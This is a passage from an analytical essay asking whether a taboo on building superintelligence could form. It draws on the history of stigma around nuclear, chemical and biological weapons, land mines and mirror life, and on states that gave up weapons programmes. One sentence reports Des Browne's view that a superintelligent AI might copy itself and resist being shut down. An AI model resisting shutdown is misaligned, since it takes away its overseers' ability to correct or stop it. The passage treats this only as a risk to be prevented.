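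Yet people in these countries say they abhor nuclear weapons, and many support abolishing them. A survey of 1,500 Americans by the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst found that 83 per cent think another nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal. The framing of the Iran story helps reconcile the two sets of results. It presents the bombing as a tragic choice between two sacred values, and Tetlock found that people often give way when a choice is framed like that. The surveys that use the story therefore show how a norm gives way when someone sets soldiers' lives against it. A government tempted to use the bomb would probably make the same argument.

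A weapon's stigma can also be out of proportion to the harm it does. In a survey experiment, 2,350 Americans and Britons correctly judged nuclear weapons to be more destructive and indiscriminate than chemical ones, but were more averse to chemical strikes. In a follow-up, people tended to associate chemical weapons with terrorists and "rogue states", and nuclear weapons with modern powers.

### What surveys can show about leaders

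Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the stories in these studies are fictitious and leave out real political stakes. Their own experiment, run before the 2016 presidential election, used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, in *International Organization*, accepts that the evidence is impressive but argues that the theory behind it is flawed in ways that make past and future restraint harder to understand. Sagan himself, in *Washington Monthly*, was cautious about applying the Iran results to a crisis with North Korea, because prominent people would probably speak out against a strike.

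Other experiments show that public support for nuclear strikes is easy to reduce. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reminded respondents of the ethical and legal norms against targeting civilians, support for destroying the Iranian city fell. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells got a similar effect with vivid descriptions of the aftermath of a nuclear blast. A study of Japanese, South Korean and American citizens found little support for nuclear strikes on North Korea, even in retaliation.

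A more basic objection is that officials, not the public, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Earlier research found that officials were strongly averse to nuclear use even where it offered a major military advantage. Smetana and colleagues surveyed 103 members of the UK Parliament, along with 420 American and 406 British government employees in policy jobs. Respondents imagined being national security adviser after an Iranian nerve-agent missile attack had killed at least 4,700 of their country's troops. Some were told that 81 per cent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81 per cent opposed it. Among the American officials, 34 per cent were likely to advise a nuclear strike when told the public opposed it, and 57 per cent when told the public supported it. The share rose from 26 to 42 per cent among British officials and from 19 to 35 per cent among parliamentarians,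 though the result for the small group of parliamentarians narrowly missed statistical significance.

Public opinion therefore matters to officials, which answers part of the objection. It had less effect in a second scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. But the first result is also evidence against a strong taboo. With four-fifths of the public opposed, about a third of the American officials would still probably have recommended nuclear first use. Most of these officials were not senior, and they had no real decision to make, but they were not too ashamed to tell a researcher they would recommend it.

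Foreign publics may not condemn a nuclear strike. Schwartz (2024) found Americans surprisingly supportive of nuclear strikes by allied or partner governments. The taboo's strength also varies among nuclear states. CNDP's *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?* reports Tannenwald's view that India is weakening the taboo by drifting away from its promise of no first use, and that the taboo is weak in Pakistan, where people see the bomb as the ultimate defence against India.

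### Chemical attacks and denials

Governments have repeatedly broken the ban on chemical weapons. Iraq began attacking Iranian troops with mustard gas in 1983, and UN specialists confirmed in 1984 that it had also used a nerve agent. Iraq denied this for years before its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted in July 1988 that it had used chemical weapons, but said that Iran had used gas first. The UN Security Council condemned the Iraqi attacks in 1986 but imposed no sanctions, and Western governments that feared an Iranian victory went on helping Iraq. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of civilians, and the US State Department suggested that Iran shared the blame. By Jurkovich's test, which looks at how others treat a violator, the norm was weak. It later recovered, and in 1993 governments opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature.

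Syria was punished more heavily for using chemical weapons. In August 2013, a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed at least hundreds of people. The Syrian government blamed the rebels. Britain's House of Commons voted against military action, but under threat of American strikes Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. It nevertheless continued its chemical attacks. International investigators held it responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018. President Assad called the Khan Shaykhun attack a fabrication, and Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase after Khan Shaykhun, and struck again with Britain and France after Douma. Conventional bombs and shells killed far more Syrians than gas did but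 brought no comparable response, so the permissive effect that Tannenwald describes for nuclear weapons also applied to chemical weapons.

The allegations in Ukraine are harder to settle. In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and of using tear gas as a weapon of war, which the Convention also forbids. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that such attacks were increasing. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Convention, found tear gas in samples from Ukrainian trenches but did not say who had used it. Russia denies the charges and makes similar ones against Ukraine, but in December 2023 a Russian naval infantry brigade wrote on its Telegram channel that it was dropping tear-gas grenades on Ukrainian positions. I expect the taboo to weaken first for tear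 gas, because soldiers may see little shame in using a chemical that police forces use on crowds.

 

All three governments used chemical weapons against people who could not retaliate with them, as a theory of deterrence would predict. But all three denied doing so, and none argued that chemical weapons were acceptable, even though Iraq and Syria were fighting for survival and had more urgent concerns than their reputations.

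### Leaving the mine and cluster munition treaties

Five European states left the land mine treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing worsening security. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland together recommended withdrawal, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. The three Baltic states notified the United Nations on 27 June, and their withdrawals took effect on 27 December. Finland's followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Petteri Orpo, the Finnish prime minister, said that Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for a changed security environment. Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, on 6 March 2025, also citing the danger from Russia.

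Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal from the mine treaty cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. Russia never joined, and has laid mines across much of Ukraine. The United States, also outside the treaty, had agreed in November 2024 to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines.

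The departing governments acted openly and did not deny that mines harm civilians. They promised to follow the laws of war and use mines responsibly, which is the kind of graded rule that Hughes rejected for gas. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision and warned that it would weaken the stigma against mines, making it easier for warring factions elsewhere to use them. Campaigners also protested, but allies imposed no penalty that might have made the five states reconsider.

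The norm against mines had looked like one of the great successes of the 1990s, yet governments in good standing gave it up within months once they thought they needed mines, and their neighbours' opinion of them hardly changed. By the definitions used here, mines carried a stigma in these countries but not a taboo. The stigma still had some effect while the danger seemed remote, since all five countries had joined the treaty and given up a weapon that Finland, at least, had long relied on to defend its border.

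### Dividing the credit

Self-interest largely explains when states have broken or abandoned weapons taboos. Iraq and Syria used gas when they were in difficulty and their victims could not retaliate, and the members of the mine treaty closest to Russia left after Russia had invaded a neighbour. The survey respondents also gave up their objections as the military benefit grew. Deterrence and nuclear weapons' limited usefulness would probably have prevented most use of them since the 1950s even without a taboo.

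The taboo against chemical weapons is more visible in how governments carry out breaches and in the consequences they face. Military interest alone does not easily explain Syria's denials or the American strikes in reply to a chlorine attack. The best evidence for a nuclear taboo comes from the few wars in which a nuclear state had a plausible target and no retaliation to fear, yet did not use its weapons. Even then, leaders may have held back largely out of concern for their reputation, and a government that cares only about its reputation will act differently if it thinks that nobody will find out, or that winning will make people forgive it.

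The taboos on gas and nuclear weapons were also easier to keep because armies could usually get what they wanted by other means, such as high explosive. A taboo on building superintelligence might lack this advantage. When a forbidden weapon seemed to offer something no permitted weapon could, as mines did to Finland and Poland, the norm lasted only as long as governments thought they could do without the weapon.

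## Has stigma ever attached to building a technology, not only to using it?

The taboos on gas and nuclear weapons concern their use, and armies have stockpiled both without breaking the taboos. People who want a taboo on uncontrollable superintelligence want it to cover building as well, because they doubt that anyone would have a chance to hold back from using it once it was built.

### Why restraint would have to come earlier

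A taboo on use restrains whoever decides whether to use a technology. A president with a nuclear arsenal can decline to use it in one crisis after another. Nobody would have that choice with an uncontrollable system once it was running, because any harm it did would follow from the decision to build it and switch it on. Use and development merge for such a system, so anyone who objects to what it might do has to object before it exists.

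Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes this argument in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He calls a nuclear weapon an instrument and superintelligence an agent, which could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. He also recalls that some scientists feared the first atomic test, in 1945, would ignite the atmosphere. Had they been right, the test itself would have caused the catastrophe, and a promise never to use the bomb in war would not have prevented it. Scientists calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne objects that AI scientists have no such reassuring calculation.

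The argument assumes that the system would be uncontrollable, which its builders generally don't expect. They expect to train a system, test it and then decide whether to release it. If they are right, they can still decide against release, and a taboo on dangerous uses might be enough, but if they are wrong, they may find out too late. A taboo on building would therefore have to stigmatize people for taking a risk that they may sincerely believe they aren't taking.

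Development also lacks some of the features that helped people condemn weapons. It is gradual. German troops released chlorine on a particular day in April 1915, whereas a company would approach superintelligence through a series of increasingly capable models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. Much of the work also happens out of sight, so the same draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to expose forbidden research. And the work has none of the victims its opponents fear until it succeeds, while in the meantime it yields products that people like.

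These objections suggest that a taboo on building is hard to form even where it is the only kind that would help, but they don't refute the argument that use and development merge. Governments have banned the development of several weapons, usually long after they banned their use.

### From bans on use to bans on development

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons, and several governments went on making and stockpiling them on a large scale.

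The Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons in 1925, but a ban on developing them came only with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Its parties promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Britain had proposed in 1968 that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and the United States gave up its own offensive programme the next year. Many officers thought germs too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, which made them easier to renounce. The Convention provided for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped negotiate it, secretly expanded its biological weapons work afterwards.

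The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons in its first article. It came 68 years after the Geneva Protocol banned their use in war. Armies valued chemical weapons more than biological ones. Many of the ingredients also have ordinary industrial uses, so the negotiators had to define a chemical weapon largely by its purpose. They also wanted factory inspections, which the superpowers accepted only as the Cold War was ending. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared.

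The order was different for nuclear weapons. The NPT of 1968 forbids most states to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" the weapons but does not prohibit their use. The first worldwide treaty to ban their use, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017, also bans development, testing, production and possession. The ban on building came 49 years before the ban on use for the states that the NPT restricts. A nuclear-armed state that joined the 2017 treaty would accept both bans at once, but none has joined.

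A treaty is only partial evidence of stigma, as the diplomats' parking tickets showed. Stronger evidence is that no government openly claims to have a biological weapons programme, and those accused of having one deny it. India called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a "peaceful nuclear explosion", even though it had never signed the NPT and so was not breaking it. In 1998 it openly tested weapons and declared itself a nuclear power. The stigma of building a nuclear weapon seems to depend on who builds it and can fade, while building a biological weapon is disgraceful for anyone.

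Supporters of a ban on superintelligence often cite these treaties. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites chemical weapons as a dangerous technology that governments have already banned. The example shows that governments can forbid development, but they did so only after gas had been used in several wars. A ban on superintelligence would have to come before there was evidence of that kind.

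### Blinding lasers

In the 1980s and early 1990s several countries worked on lasers that could permanently blind soldiers from a distance. In October 1995 governments added a protocol on these lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Campaigners often cite the protocol as a ban on a weapon that armies did not yet rely on.

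However, the protocol only forbids states from using lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness or transferring them to anyone else. A party may still develop, build and keep such lasers. The protocol also exempts blindness caused incidentally by lasers with other military purposes, such as measuring range.

Even so, the ban seems to have discouraged development. The United States cancelled its most advanced project, a laser mounted on a rifle, in the month that governments adopted the protocol. A Chinese manufacturer had already advertised a portable blinding laser for export, but no open trade in these weapons followed. An army has little reason to pay for a weapon it is not allowed to fire. A company building superintelligence, by contrast, can earn money from each system along the way, and a ban on harmful uses would not remove that incentive.

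| Weapon | Treaty ban on use | Treaty ban on development | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 1925 | 1972 | 47 years |
| Chemical | 1925 | 1993 | 68 years |
| Nuclear | 2017 | 1968 for most states (manufacture), 2017 for any that join the later treaty | Building banned 49 years before use, or both together |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | None | 31 years without a ban by 2026 |

### Nuclear test explosions

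The norm against nuclear testing applies to one step in development. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which followed public alarm about fallout, banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but the nuclear powers continued testing underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Governments had carried out more than 2,000 tests by then, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced any since. North Korea's test of September 2017 was the last announced before 2026.

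States have largely obeyed the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, although it has never entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

The norm has come under more strain recently. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said these tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear explosion in 2020, which China denied. Both the accusation and the denial imply that testing is shameful, though an accuser can also use such a charge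 to justify resuming its own tests.

The norm against nuclear testing has an advantage over a general ban on development, because a test is a single event and seismographs around the world can detect all but the smallest. The stigma settled on testing, the one step in the process that outsiders could see. Weapons laboratories still design and maintain warheads, using computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction, and few people outside the disarmament movement object.

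### Mirror life

Delegates to the 1899 Hague conference gave up gas shells in advance because they thought the shells unimportant, whereas scientists asked for a stop to mirror life before it existed because they thought it might be catastrophic.

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. None exists, but chemists can make some of the parts, and other researchers are learning to assemble simple cells from non-living ingredients. Immune systems recognize invaders partly by molecular shape, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

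Earlier warnings about mirror life had little effect. A 1992 letter in *Science*, quoted in Smith's *Opening remarks* (2025) to a workshop at the US National Academies, said that "synthesizers of life" should consider such dangers in detail before starting. Scientists kept the goal of creating it anyway. BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* reports that the European Union, the United States and China all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

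In December 2024, 38 researchers in nine countries published a warning in *Science* alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they asked funders not to support the work. The signatories included immunologists, ecologists, plant pathologists and two Nobel laureates. According to the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), several of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. One was Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who told Scientific American that she could list the steps to build a mirror cell and that building one was no longer science fiction.

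These former enthusiasts probably made the warning more persuasive because they were harder to dismiss as ignorant or hostile. Adamala, for example, knew the work and was giving up an ambition of her own.

Some scientists think the danger of mirror organisms is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also said that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. He expects mirror organisms to be much less virulent than drug-resistant germs. Nobody can settle some of these questions without making a mirror organism, so the norm against making one has to rest on a disputed forecast.

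Institutions responded over the next two years, mostly with statements:

- At a 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975, participants signed an entreaty against creating mirror life. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports the disappointment of Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, that no immediate moratorium followed the warning.
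- In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in a brief published by United Nations University, called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and those of mirror molecules low.

The American government went further in July 2026. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Scientists who get such results by accident must stop at once and report them within 24 hours, or they can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded work, and a ban would require a new law, but universities that take federal money must report such research whoever pays for it. The policy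 also contains a moral judgment, that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance".

No binding international ban on mirror life exists, and scientists disagree about which earlier steps a ban should cover. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written after a September 2026 meeting in Singapore, explains that the techniques that lead towards a mirror bacterium also yield useful medicines. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Many scientists see the mirror ribosome as the important milestone, because ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins. Some think making one would bring mirror life closer for little benefit, while others think it would be a useful tool and still far from a living cell. Fady would prefer that nobody made one. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company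 working on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the line should not be drawn just before the final bad outcome, because a small breach would then put the world at risk.

*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study for the RAND research institute, argues for prevention on the same grounds as Browne, that the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible. It therefore rejects the usual policy of watching a technology develop and managing its harms. It also recommends that the United States promise not to create mirror life even if the country suspects that others are trying, whereas Cold War governments usually treated such a suspicion as a reason to build.

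By the summer of 2026, nobody knew of any group trying to make a mirror organism. Campaigners against superintelligence want the same restraint on building, and scientists achieved it, for the time being, without anyone being harmed. They also gave up very little. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, while mirror bacteria appear to offer no substantial benefit. Oehm similarly points out that the useful part of the research (mirror molecules) is mostly separate from the dangerous part (mirror bacteria).

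The stigma on building mirror life is also untested, because nobody has yet announced an attempt. Kalra and colleagues expect that some people may still try, perhaps because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the risk, or hope for a weapon they could control. A norm based on a shared judgement of danger will have the least influence on people who don't share that judgement.

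## Why have states given up weapons programmes they could have completed?

Some governments have given up far more than the scientists who renounced mirror life. Sweden spent two decades preparing to build nuclear weapons before promising not to, and South Africa took apart six finished bombs. A renunciation is a state's decision to give up a weapon or programme that it has or could complete. Renunciations are useful evidence on whether a taboo against building superintelligence could form, because these governments had both the means and some reason to continue.

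### How many states stopped

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted thirty-one states that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Sixteen or seventeen launched one (summaries of the study differ), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver.

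*Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), from the research website Our World in Data, uses Bleek's figures. It classes a state as "considering" the weapons if its leaders examine whether to acquire them or increase its ability to do so, and as "pursuing" them only if it has an active programme. More than a dozen states were considering or pursuing them in the late 1970s, and almost all stopped, according to the website's *Nuclear Weapons*. South Africa is the only state that has dismantled a whole arsenal. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up Soviet warheads left on their territory but never had operational control of them.

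These figures make restraint look easier than it was. Fourteen of the thirty-one states never launched a programme, but ten of the seventeen that did went on to complete theirs. Governments found it much easier to stop before they had committed themselves. Not every state that stopped chose to, as international inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

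### Sweden

Swedish officers asked for a study of atomic weapons within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how the government then designed its civilian reactors to supply plutonium for bombs as well. By 1955 the defence research agency had concluded that Sweden could build a weapon once it had the plutonium, and its scientists planned an arsenal of 100 small battlefield weapons.

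Sweden's commander-in-chief called publicly for nuclear weapons in 1954, and the ruling Social Democrats split over the question. Tage Erlander, the prime minister, at first favoured the bomb. In 1956 he persuaded his party's board to postpone the decision, and he and successive committees kept postponing it for a decade. Parliament meanwhile paid for "protection research", officially a study of how to defend the country against nuclear attack, but scientists used it to continue working on weapons design.

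The delay helped both sides, but it helped the bomb's opponents more. The party's women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, campaigned against it along with churches, unions and a network of well-known writers and academics. That network kept communists out of prominent positions so that nobody could use them to discredit the network. In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes polled wanted nuclear weapons and 36 per cent did not. By 1965, 17 per cent wanted them and 69 per cent did not.

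Sweden's armed forces also lost interest in nuclear weapons. The army and navy feared that the air force would take most of the nuclear budget, and the air force feared that paying for bombs would mean giving up a new fighter aircraft. The United States gained influence by selling Sweden missiles, and it cut the price of enriched uranium for buyers who promised not to make weapons with it. In 1960 the US National Security Council decided that America should be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack. There is no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government about this decision, but Swedish commanders came to believe that American nuclear weapons protected them.

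In 1961 Prime Minister Tage Erlander told his foreign minister that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. When Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968, it still lacked a plant for extracting plutonium and a secure supply of heavy water, which its reactors needed. It gave up a bomb that it could have built but was not close to finishing.

### South Africa

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons programme after it had built working bombs. In a speech to parliament on 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the government had decided in 1974 to develop a small nuclear deterrent and had completed six of seven planned devices. Only a few ministers knew about the programme. If the region became dangerous enough, the government planned to tell the United States or another major power about the bombs in confidence, hoping to persuade it to intervene.

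Foreign pressure failed for years to stop South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. Pauly (2025), in *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, recounts that in August 1977, after Soviet satellites photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert, the American ambassador threatened serious consequences. South Africa cancelled a planned test and promised not to build a bomb, then built one in secret. Its officials had concluded that the world would punish them for apartheid, the system of white minority rule, whatever they did about nuclear weapons. Andre Buys, who later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy, said, "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

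When South African ministers reviewed the nuclear programme in September 1985, sanctions were already hurting the economy. The ministers kept the target of seven weapons and paid for new facilities. Pauly argues that threats work only if the state being threatened believes that giving in will end the punishment, and the South Africans did not believe it. In 1986 the US Congress linked the nuclear programme to apartheid in law by including the ban on nuclear trade in its anti-apartheid measures.

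De Klerk became president in 1989 and decided within months to end South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. An independent auditor monitored the dismantling of the weapons, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk cited the ceasefire in Angola, the agreed withdrawal of 50,000 Cuban troops and the end of the Cold War, which he said had made the deterrent "not only superfluous" but an obstacle to foreign relations. He also expected joining the treaty to make it easier to trade in nuclear technology.

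De Klerk's explanation left out what most scholars consider the main cause. White rule was ending, and the government did not want to hand nuclear weapons to Nelson Mandela's African National Congress. Pauly accepts this view and adds that de Klerk had a personal moral aversion to the weapons. CIA's *South Africa* (1993), an intelligence brief written the day after the programme was disclosed, describes the disclosure as an attempt to end foreign and domestic scrutiny. Suspicions that South Africa was still hiding material had begun to harm its nuclear exports.

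### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s, Argentina and Brazil were rivals, both ruled by military governments. Each secretly worked on enriching uranium, which can fuel reactors or, if enriched further, bombs. Historians disagree about whether either government ever decided to build a weapon. But both refused to join the NPT, which they saw as a way to disarm states that had no weapons, and both claimed a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions.

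The rivalry between Argentina and Brazil had begun to fade before military rule ended in either country. They settled a dispute over a dam on the Paraná river in 1979, and Brazil gave Argentina diplomatic support during the Falklands War of 1982. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney signed a joint declaration on nuclear policy that November, and in 1987 and 1988 they visited each other's enrichment plants. In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor de Mello, threw lime into a deep shaft that the Brazilian air force had dug, apparently for a nuclear test. Two months later the two governments jointly renounced nuclear explosives. Under a 1991 agreement, each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants. Argentina joined the NPT only in 1995, and Brazil in 1998.

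### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The army had been developing them since 1943, and large trials in the Pacific during the 1960s had suggested that they could work over wide areas. Nixon said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins, and by 1973 the army had destroyed its stocks.

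Nixon also had more practical reasons, including the officers' doubts about using germs in battle. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that the United States had no interest in pioneering a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. Nixon was also keeping nuclear weapons, which were more dependable, and his speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would use them to answer any germ attack.

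The decision to defer the neutron bomb had less support. President Carter put off production in April 1978, and President Reagan ordered it to go ahead in 1981.

### Competing explanations

Most analysts start with security, arguing that states want nuclear weapons when they face a serious threat and have nobody to protect them, and lose interest when the threat recedes or an ally offers protection. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, rate each state they study by the threat it faced, its power relative to its enemies and the protection its allies gave it. The timing of South Africa's decisions fits this explanation well, since it started its programme as Soviet influence grew nearby and stopped as Cuban troops left. Swedish commanders worried less once they thought America would defend them. Argentina fits badly, because it lost a war to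 nuclear-armed Britain in 1982 and had no protector, yet moved away from the bomb over the following decade.

Allies and suppliers can also apply pressure, and this is sometimes easier when a technology is dual use, meaning that it has both accepted and forbidden uses. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that a civilian nuclear industry makes a state better able to build a bomb, but also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly. Sweden, for example, was open to pressure because it depended on American fuel. South Africa also had a nuclear industry, but it put up with the sanctions.

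In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen argues that leaders whose supporters depend on exports, loans and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons because the bomb frightens investors and trading partners, while leaders who rely on protected industries and the military find it more attractive. This helps to explain why South Africa's government ignored sanctions in 1985 but wanted to rejoin the world economy four years later. It also fits the last stage in Argentina and Brazil, since Collor and the Argentine president Carlos Menem were opening their economies when they renounced nuclear explosives. But Alfonsín and Sarney had begun the rapprochement when both economies were much more closed. The theory also fits less well with Sweden, which was a trading nation both when it wanted the bomb and when it stopped wanting it, and with Nixon, who had no foreign investors to reassure when he gave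 up biological weapons.

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans argues that the leaders who choose to build the bomb are usually "oppositional nationalists", who both fear an enemy and feel their nation is at least its equal. Few leaders combine the two feelings, which would explain why so few states build the weapon. He thinks Argentina's rulers, even the generals, were proud but not afraid, so they wanted nuclear technology but not bombs. South Africa's change of leader from P. W. Botha, who had pressed on with the arsenal, to de Klerk also fits the theory, although the war in Angola was ending at the same time. Erlander is harder for Hymans to explain because he changed his mind while in office, after what he called years of "reading, discussing and thinking". Because the theory concerns nuclear weapons, it does little to explain Nixon's decision.

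Maria Rost Rublee gives the most weight to norms. *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) describes three ways norms work. Others may persuade a government that the bomb is wrong or useless, the government may still want the bomb but conform to avoid disapproval, or it may imitate countries it admires. Of the four countries, Sweden is her strongest case. Its diplomats were promoting disarmament abroad, so arming would have embarrassed them, and the public was turning against the bomb at home. Still, the reason Erlander gave his foreign minister was vulnerability, not shame. In South Africa the shaming was intense, but most of it was about apartheid, and for years it made the government less willing to give way. Argentina and Brazil gave up nuclear explosives years before they accepted the treaty that embodied the wider norm.

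Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, interviewed dozens of South African policymakers and found partial support for several theories. The four cases together also seem to partly support several theories. Stigma had the most effect in Sweden, where it reached voters and gave party members a reason to resist their own leader. No government in these cases gave up a weapon it still thought it needed. Disapproval influenced governments that already had doubts, and it gave them a respectable way to stop.

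### Technologies that nobody finished

People have also abandoned technologies other than nuclear weapons. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. The Soviet Union abandoned a national computer network. Investors in England neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

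Maas cautions that many of the cases need more research, and that it is often hard to tell why people stopped. He does not claim that restraint on AI would be easy, or even desirable. But he thinks people underestimate how common restraint has been, because a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace, and people who do hear of one tend to assume that it could never have worked.

Technologies are sometimes abandoned because they work poorly, which can make the effect of culture or treaties hard to judge. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a taste for petrol cars as more masculine. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting online on Maas's essay, finds this implausible and points to the weakness of the batteries, whose energy density grew about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Both may be partly right, since a short range could have made the cars seem less adventurous.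 Maas also credits treaties with ending American efforts to control the weather during the Vietnam War. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, also counts the 1977 ban as a success, but notes that the methods were unreliable and that nobody has yet made weather control useful to an army.

A list of abandoned technologies is therefore weak evidence unless it records what people gave up. In its *Resisted technological temptations project*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, tries to estimate the value forgone in each case. The project looks for technologies that people had large incentives to pursue but resisted because of ethical concerns or risks to others. That standard would exclude many of Maas's examples. South Africa's six bombs would come closer to meeting it than most, because they existed and presumably worked, though by 1990 the government expected little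 benefit from keeping them.

### Will any useful technology eventually be built?

People who think a taboo on superintelligence is hopeless often say that someone will eventually build any useful technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom states this idea precisely in his "technology completion conjecture", which holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases.

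The renunciations do not refute this conjecture, since ten states built the bomb even though Sweden did not. But the conjecture does not predict when a capability will arrive. Sandberg notes that Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the 1820s and that engineers built most of it only in 1991. A taboo that delayed superintelligence that long would give several generations time to learn how to control it. The conjecture also assumes that people do nothing effective to prevent the technology, and Sandberg regards the danger of world-ending technologies as a good reason to try. Governments made a similar effort when they worried that nuclear reactors would spread the bomb, and their controls made it spread more slowly than they had feared.

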